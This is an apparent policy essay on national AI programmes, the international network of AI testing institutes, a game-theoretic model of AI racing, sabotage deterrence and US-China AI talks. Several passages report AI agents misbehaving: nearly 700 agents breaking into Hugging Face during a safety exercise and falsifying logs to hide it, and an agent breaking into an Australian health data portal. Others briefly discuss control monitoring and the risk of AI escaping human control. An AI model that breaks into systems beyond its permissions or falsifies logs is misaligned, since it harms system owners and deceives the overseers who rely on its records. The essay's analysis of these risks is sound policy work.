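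In her doctoral thesis, *The Ripple Effects of Technology Outflow Restrictions on an International Ecosystem*, Chen (2023) found to her surprise that sanctions meant to protect American technology had reduced American companies' influence on standards relative to Huawei's. She built a game-theoretic model to explain this. She also found that companies responded to political risk by cooperating more with partners from their own country, which she calls "huddling".

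A companion study, *Who steps into the void?*, uses submitted proposals to track 67 companies, none of them American or Huawei, through 535 3GPP meetings. Companies gained influence if they had the technical ability to replace one side of the split or could carry information between the two sides. Technical ability helped more when the other participants already knew the company well. This might encourage a country caught between the United States and China, since a respected outsider can become more important when the two stop talking.

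Sanctions may keep companies out of standards bodies even after the government makes clear that they can take part. SPEC, an American organisation that develops performance tests for computers, ended Huawei's membership for fear of breaking US sanctions. According to ITIF's *The US-China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards* (2023), the Commerce Department did not make clear until 2023 that Huawei and other Chinese companies could rejoin. They had not done so by August of that year.

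American industry hadn't asked for this kind of confrontation. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) examined comments that 15 American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, had sent to a government study of China's role in standards bodies. Most didn't think China was breaking the rules, but they worried about how well it organised its companies and wanted Washington to make it easier for American companies to take part in those bodies.

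Companies that set mobile standards have a strong commercial reason to keep meeting even when their governments are quarrelling, because phones have to work on one another's networks. AI developers have less commercial pressure to agree on safety standards, because a model works even if its developer's safety tests differ from everyone else's. A vague export rule could therefore do more lasting damage in AI than in mobile standards. For example, American companies might stop discussing dangerous capabilities with foreign testers because their lawyers advised against it.

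### The institutes and their network

Britain and the United States founded the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. At a summit in Seoul the following May, ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of these institutes. The governments aimed to develop common tests so that Canada, for example, could use a result from Japan.

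The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise in late 2024, which tested an open-weight model from Meta. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In July 2025 the network tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), focusing on leaks of sensitive information and on cybersecurity. These exercises are modest, but they address a problem that a treaty alone cannot solve, which is that two governments can agree on a rule and still disagree about whether a model meets it.

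The network's politics changed quickly in 2025. In February, the Trump administration cancelled plans for American institute staff to attend the Paris summit, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's final statement. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, which observers took as a sign that it would work less on problems such as biased algorithms. In June, the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

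The American centre was given a new job when it was renamed. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists its tasks, which include testing whether American and foreign models can help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". It therefore represents American interests in shaping the common tests it helps to develop. Its partners can still use its technical findings, but they have reason to check any that would benefit American companies.

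In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Their institutes are very unequal. Japan's has about 23 staff, Singapore's gets S$10 million a year, and Australia announced its institute only in November 2025. Kenya joined without giving details of the institute it would contribute.

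The American centre changed its name again in October 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might give testers more influence over American policy, but it could also make it harder for foreign institutes to tell a scientific judgement from a political one.

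China isn't a member, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China said the organisation would coordinate rules and help developing countries build their own capacity. Three days before Li's proposal, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

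The two organisations have different purposes, so a country could belong to both. The network is a small technical group for governments that test models. China's proposal mainly targets countries that want access to AI, which helps to explain its appeal. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, finds that debates about AI sovereignty rarely focus on cyberattacks, biological threats or AI systems that escape human control. Governments worry more about dependence, and many regard these dangers as remote. Foreigners mostly talked about the "kill switch" even after the order against Anthropic, which showed that American officials considered its models dangerous.

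Stanford FSI suggests that the United States could offer reliable access to frontier AI in exchange for commitments on safety and security. Countries that fear being cut off would then have a reason to adopt common standards. But Stanford FSI doubts that other countries trust American promises enough for this to work, and a country with no minerals, energy or valuable data to offer would have little power to hold Washington to the deal.

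### Checking a foreign model

Supporters of national programmes reply that common standards don't help a government much if it can't tell whether a model meets them. A country without its own experts and computers has to rely on what the developer or the developer's government says. On this view, countries need some national capacity in order to cooperate, because an institute that can't run tests has no results of its own to share.

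Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a national programme can produce safety work that others use. Its departing chief scientist writes in *Reflections on AISI* that other governments have widely used its results on Anthropic's Mythos. The institute has also studied how to stop a model from doing harm even if the model is trying to. No developer had such defences when this work began, so researchers played attackers and defenders in simulations. OpenAI and Anthropic now monitor their models in this way, although the chief scientist doesn't claim that the institute caused this. The chief scientist is also trying to recruit a successor, and so has a reason to be enthusiastic.

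The chief scientist came from DeepMind believing that most good safety research had to happen inside AI companies, but now calls that belief a "bad take". Independent researchers can try strategies that the companies neglect. But according to the essay, some work, such as large-scale training or studying the inner workings of the newest models, goes most smoothly inside a company.

Testing takes far less compute than building a competitor. At one byte per parameter, even a model as large as Kimi K3 would fit on 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or two servers costing roughly $1 million in total. Thorough testing would need more machines to run many copies at once, but even a small country could afford it. Most members of the network mainly lack skilled people, who are harder to find than machines.

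A tester needs the developer's permission to test a closed model, however many servers the tester has. The British institute had skilled staff, public money and a good reputation, and Anthropic still released Mythos 5.1 without the institute's involvement. The reply is therefore a good argument for hiring testers and buying them some computers, but a much weaker one for building gigafactories or a national frontier model.

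The EU's AI Office has a legal right to demand access to models on the EU market, which the British institute lacks. Combining that right with British expertise would make a stronger check than either alone. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have a confidentiality agreement with it, but the British institute isn't a regulator.

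## Whether national AI programmes make an arms race worse

"Arms race" can mean two contests over AI, and a national programme may add to one without affecting the other. In a race for weapons, governments buy autonomous drones or cyberattack tools. Each purchase makes rival countries less safe, so they buy more. In a race for general AI, developers compete to build better models sooner, and the main danger is that they skip precautions to get ahead. Hogarth mostly meant the race for general AI, though he saw a smaller race for weapons within it.

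Civilian and military AI overlap because a model that writes office software can also find weaknesses in an enemy's networks. Armed forces also pay attention to civilian advances. China's army took note of AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, and workshops began to discuss what the match meant for military command.

How much a national programme adds to the race for weapons depends mostly on its customers. Switzerland's Apertus model threatens nobody, but a company that needs its own government's money may find it hard to refuse military work. Google did refuse in 2018, after more than 4,000 employees protested against a Pentagon contract. Google co-founder Sergey Brin thought it was better for peace if armed forces worked with international companies like his rather than only with nationalistic defence contractors. AI nationalism instead encourages each country to have its own company.

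### A model of a race to build AI first

The effect on the race for general AI is harder to judge. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used game theory in *Racing to the Precipice* to work out when competing developers would take dangerous risks.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

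score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

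The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters. If µ is 1, the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams equals the advantage a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 5, dropping precautions rarely makes up for a lack of skill.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The answer depends on what the teams know. In each case, safety can't go above 1:

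| What each team knows | Safety level in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | s = µ ÷ (e × n) |
| Only its own capability | s = c ÷ (e × n − e + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | s = gap ÷ e, for the leading team |

The gap is the difference in capability between the leading team and its nearest rival. To see where it comes into the formula, suppose the leader chooses a safety level of s. The rival can overtake it only by going below s − gap, so winning would be worth at most s − gap to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The rival stops trying to overtake when these are equal:

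s − gap = s × (1 − e), so s = gap ÷ e

If the leader took more precautions than this, the rival would gain by undercutting it.

Consider two teams, A with a capability of 0.8 and B with 0.6, when µ is 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 60% | 47% |
| Everyone's capability | 80% | 60% |

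Team A wins in every case. It would also have won if both teams had taken every precaution, with a score of −0.2 to B's −0.4. Racing therefore achieves nothing for either team and puts everyone in danger.

At an enmity of 0.5, both teams would be better off agreeing to full safety. If they know each other's capabilities, the agreement raises the expected value of the race from 0.4 to 1 for A, and from 0.2 to 0.5 for B. But B could then cheat by cutting its safety to just under 0.8 and winning, which would be worth almost 0.8 to it, so the agreement works only if A can check what B is doing.

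Knowledge of capabilities makes matters worse for A and B because they are close together. If A knows that B is just behind, it takes fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are always safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, though they note that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Their model doesn't cover letting inspectors check a rival's safety precautions, so the finding isn't an argument against doing so.

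### When extra teams raise the risk

A and B are only one possible pair. Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might draw, with enmity at 0.5, gives the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
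| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Going from two teams to five makes the race more dangerous when skill matters little, whatever the teams know about capability. If they know everyone's capability, adding those teams makes the race more dangerous even when skill matters a lot, because another team is more likely to be close behind the leader.

Extra teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because then only weak teams take risks. With µ at 5, a team in a two-team race takes risks if its capability is below 1.5, and there is a 9% chance that both teams are below that limit. In a five-team race the limit rises to 3, but the chance that all five are below it is only 8%. Even then, the winner is usually the team closest to the limit, so it takes only small risks.

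Armstrong and colleagues conclude that persuading teams to merge usually helps, while splitting them up would help only in very specific situations. A shared European laboratory would therefore be better than five national ones with the same chance of winning.

The model is deliberately simple. It has one winner and one possible disaster, while real developers release a new AI system every few months and can learn from small accidents. It also leaves out the commercial value of precautions. A bank, for example, won't buy an AI system that breaks into other companies' computers. For national programmes, the most important assumption is that every team draws its capability from the same range and so starts with an equal chance of winning, but Britain and Canada don't have the same chance as the United States.

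### How a distant follower could still matter

Suppose a third team, C, joins the race with a capability of only 0.1. If everyone knows this, A behaves as before, because its precautions depend only on the gap between it and B. But if each team knows only its own capability, A can't tell that C is weak. At an enmity of 0.5, A's safety level falls from 0.53 to 0.4 just because it has another competitor.

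A national programme that publishes its results is less likely to make the leaders reckless than one that works in secret. For example, Mistral Large 4's scores are public, and they are so far behind those of the leading models that they give OpenAI no reason to skip a safety test.

A programme like this could still make the race more dangerous in other ways.

**The leaders might react to a national programme.** A small programme is unlikely to provoke them, but something like Leicht's $500 billion joint project could, since it would buy three million chips and recruit most of its staff from American laboratories. Those laboratories might then rush to release models before their methods leaked.

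A country can also speed up the leaders by helping them. In *Europe 2031: A Response* (2026), Sarah Weiler, who studies foreign policy, objects to the proposal that Europe should attract American data centres. She thinks a large European building programme might accelerate AI development and give more power to the same few companies. Its effect on the pace of development depends on what is scarce. While chips are the main constraint, a chip that goes to Spain can't go to Texas, so the programme mostly moves computing power around. If electricity becomes the main constraint, European power stations would add to the world's computing power and probably speed up AI development.

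**Dangerous capabilities might spread.** Hogarth quotes a comparison with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Building it took an exceptional team, but once the attackers had used it, others could study and copy it. An open-weight model poses the same problem because its developer can't take it back from terrorists or criminals.

Most national models add little to this risk because stronger Chinese ones are already free to download. A programme that reached the frontier would add much more, even if it never published its model, because spies would have another laboratory to steal from and a new organisation in a hurry might guard its secrets badly. Hogarth also argued that if leading laboratories respond to the risk by no longer publishing research, the largest states and companies benefit most, and everyone else has another reason to build their own AI.

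**An agreement might need more parties.** If each pair of countries made its own inspection arrangement, two countries would need one and six would need 15. A joint inspectorate would avoid that, but its members would still have to agree on what it could see. A country far behind the frontier wouldn't need to join at the start, because its cheating would hardly matter. If it later got close enough to the frontier, it could demand something in return for signing.

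### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The race model does not include the possibility of one team attacking another. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, made that possibility central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

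Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate or destroy its rivals, whether it kept control of the system or lost it. A rival that saw such a project coming would therefore try to stop it. It might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that ruined a training run, and might eventually bomb power stations or data centres. Since each superpower knows that the other would do this, neither should try to get far ahead on its own. They think the United States and China are already in this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to say clearly which projects would provoke an attack, build large data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

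Wang told Trump that America must win the AI war, but two months later he also warned against a rush to superintelligence.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has several weaknesses. Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch, but nothing comparable detects a better training method. A developer can split training between several sites. A government that attacked too early would destroy a harmless project, but waiting for certainty might leave it too late to act. Sabotage may delay a developer by only a few months if it has kept copies of its model.

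It is also unclear which threats are believable. China might corrupt an American training run, but bombing a data centre in Texas would start a war with a nuclear power. Supporters can reply that a threat doesn't have to be certain to be carried out to make a government cautious, as was true of nuclear deterrence.

In the race model, a leader can be careful when it is well ahead, but sabotage is meant to prevent anyone from getting well ahead. Sabotage that slows only the leader keeps the two sides close together, which is when they cut the most corners. Sabotage makes the race safer only if both sides slow down or give up the most dangerous projects.

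Accidents could also look like attacks. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026. The agents falsified logs to hide their activity. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might reasonably have suspected sabotage.

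Middle powers have a particular reason to worry about this strategy. If they host American data centres, those sites could become targets in a conflict between the United States and China, and the host countries might have no say in the project that provoked the attack.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. A government that believes the winner takes all has a reason to rush, distrust offers of cooperation and deliberate less carefully. Its rivals hear what it says and do the same. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warn that, in an extreme case, governments might use cyberattacks or target one another's AI researchers.

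Hogarth's history of the race gives some support to this. The Obama White House published a report on the future of AI in 2016, and people in China read and discussed it widely. China published its plan to lead the world the following year. The Pentagon warned in a 2017 report that giving China access to the same technologies might help it become superior. Each side could then cite the other's documents as proof of a race.

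False beliefs about a rival can be as dangerous as real competition. Suppose a leader is ahead by 0.3 but thinks its lead is only 0.1. If enmity is 0.5 and the leader believes it knows everyone's capability, the race model predicts that it would choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.6. The chance of disaster would double from 40% to 80%. Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The United States was ahead, but the warnings helped to justify building more missiles.

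Talk of a race can't be the whole explanation, though. China set up its chip fund in 2014, before most of this talk began. AI companies also compete because the best model earns the most money, and they would keep doing so even if politicians stopped using the word "race". Changing the language would help most where governments exaggerate the threat to get money or avoid regulation, and much less where one country really does want to dominate another.

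The fear of China also has a longer history. In *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, Kerry McInerney argues that the rhetoric of the AI race builds on Western ideas about race and empire. European colonisers treated machines as a measure of how civilised a people was, and used their own technology to justify ruling others. A contest over AI is especially likely to revive these ideas because racists have long ranked peoples by their supposed intelligence.

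McInerney connects American fears of Chinese AI to the "Yellow Peril", the old belief that Asian people threaten Western civilisation. Related stereotypes portrayed Asian labourers as machinelike and suited to repetitive work. She thinks such ideas encourage Americans to treat the rivalry as a clash of civilisations, which no treaty can settle because each side objects to what the other is. Her evidence includes a 2021 report by an American national security commission, which called the AI competition "also a values competition". She also condemns the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

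This history doesn't show that racism caused the AI race. The United States also raced the Soviet Union, OpenAI races Anthropic, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models excluded Danes as well as Chinese people. McInerney's account is more useful for explaining how rivalry with a government can turn into suspicion of a people. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran a "China Initiative" against espionage, and ended it after complaints that it treated scientists of Chinese descent as suspects. A country that treats scientists this way may also drive away researchers it needs.

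### The proposals to pace development

In 2026 some of the people leading the AI race began to ask for it to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He had changed his mind since 2023, when he thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

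AI had started to help build its own successors, and he believed this had greatly sped up progress since about the summer. The attack on Hugging Face worried him too. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This was a guess about systems that didn't exist yet. He reasoned that even one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

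His plan has three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts get employee-like access to each leading company, so that they can check how it trains models and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- **Coordination between companies in democracies.** They agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast they advance. This needs government support, partly because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.
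- **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with countries such as China, as far as they can verify them.

Embedded evaluators address the risk that B could cheat on its agreement with A without A noticing. A foreign government would find them less convincing if they all worked for American organisations.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would accept evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That is a much weaker promise, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an exercise, and a company that keeps improving its models in private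 could have the same kind of accident.

By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then suggested a law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators, and setting speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

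For the same reason, he would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The race model gives a way to judge whether restricting China's chips conflicts with asking it to cooperate. In the model, a fully informed leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity, so export controls make the leader more careful only if they increase the gap by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the safety level is 0.4. If export controls double the gap and raise enmity to 0.8, safety improves to 0.5, but if they raise enmity to 1, it stays at 0.4.

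Nobody can measure enmity between governments this precisely, and controls on China don't put the leading company further ahead of other American companies. Coordination between American companies could therefore matter more to safety than anything the United States does to China, at least in the near term.

Amodei has a commercial interest in these proposals. Anthropic has filed a confidential draft for a possible stock-market listing, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A limit on the speed of AI development for everyone would help whichever company was ahead when it began. But Anthropic would also have to hold back its own models.

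### The dialogue between the United States and China

Until 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed on very little about AI. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they would work on a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

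The US and China formally set up the dialogue when Xi visited Washington in September, along with a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI". China said it respected the American wording. Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

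In a speech that month, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing them could be valuable, since testers can explain how to check whether a model helps with biological weapons without revealing how to build a better model.

The incident channel still needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which reports to share, and would probably need technical staff to handle them. The United States has no federal law that requires such reports, and the White House accord is voluntary. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to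 focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the account from Xinhua, China's official news agency, which reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

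If Bessent's account is right, the agreement goes well beyond the one on nuclear weapons. But it is unclear what the agreement would forbid. A human could be "involved" by approving hundreds of targets chosen by an AI system, spending a few seconds on each. Neither country has announced a way to check the other's weapons, and a drone whose software lets it fire without permission looks the same from the outside as one whose software doesn't.

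The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, the United States had restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, and China had threatened countermeasures. On the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that he opposed global rules for AI, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

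Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, had already said that the September summit's limited results might be close to the most the two countries could manage. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. He still sees some value in talks that help each side understand the risks. A warning system would also help two governments that distrust each other, because either could explain an accident before the other retaliates.

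### Whether stronger middle powers would help

A channel between Washington and Beijing leaves other countries dependent on what the two governments choose to tell them. According to VOA, Australia found that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. A Chinese hospital might get an official warning about such an agent through the new channel, while an Australian hospital would depend on other arrangements.

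Hogarth believed that AI was more likely to become a global public good if smaller countries were stronger. Juijn and colleagues similarly argue that a strong Europe could be a more responsible counterbalance to the great powers. They take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, but think Europe needs leverage before it can do anything about it. Weiler replies that if Europe gains leverage by weakening its rules and speeding up development to attract American data centres, it will have given up some of what it wanted the leverage for. She compares this to Anthropic's decision to join the race because it thought a race was inevitable.

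Her objection is much stronger against some kinds of power than others. Dutch control over ASML's machines gives Europe leverage without adding a competitor at the frontier. Skilled testers are useful to everyone, and China might accept inspectors from Singapore or Switzerland more readily than American ones. A modest backup model gives a country some protection from pressure and is unlikely to make the frontrunners speed up. A joint frontier project is the most likely to hinder an agreement, because it would add a serious competitor with an expensive lead to protect.

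None of this guarantees that middle powers would use their influence for safety rather than to protect their national champions.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, thinks that national AI programmes are wrong to aim for superintelligence. His RUSI commentary, *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, calls for a British and then a worldwide ban because no state can be sovereign over a system that nobody controls. He points out that before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely unlikely before going ahead. Browne says that no one has made a comparable calculation for superintelligence, and that leading researchers are warning that the risk is not remote. He has joined more than 800 public figures in calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly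 agree that superintelligence would be safe and the public supports building it.

The argument depends on whether superintelligence would be uncontrollable. If developers find a way to control it, a country that had banned it could be at the mercy of one that hadn't. Browne's ban guards against this by ending once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, but rival governments would have to trust the same scientists.

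A national ban would also have limited effect on its own, at least if countries far behind the leaders have little influence on the pace of the race. Britain is a partial exception because a ban there would affect Google DeepMind, a London-based company that is one of the world's leading laboratories. However, Google could move the forbidden work to California.
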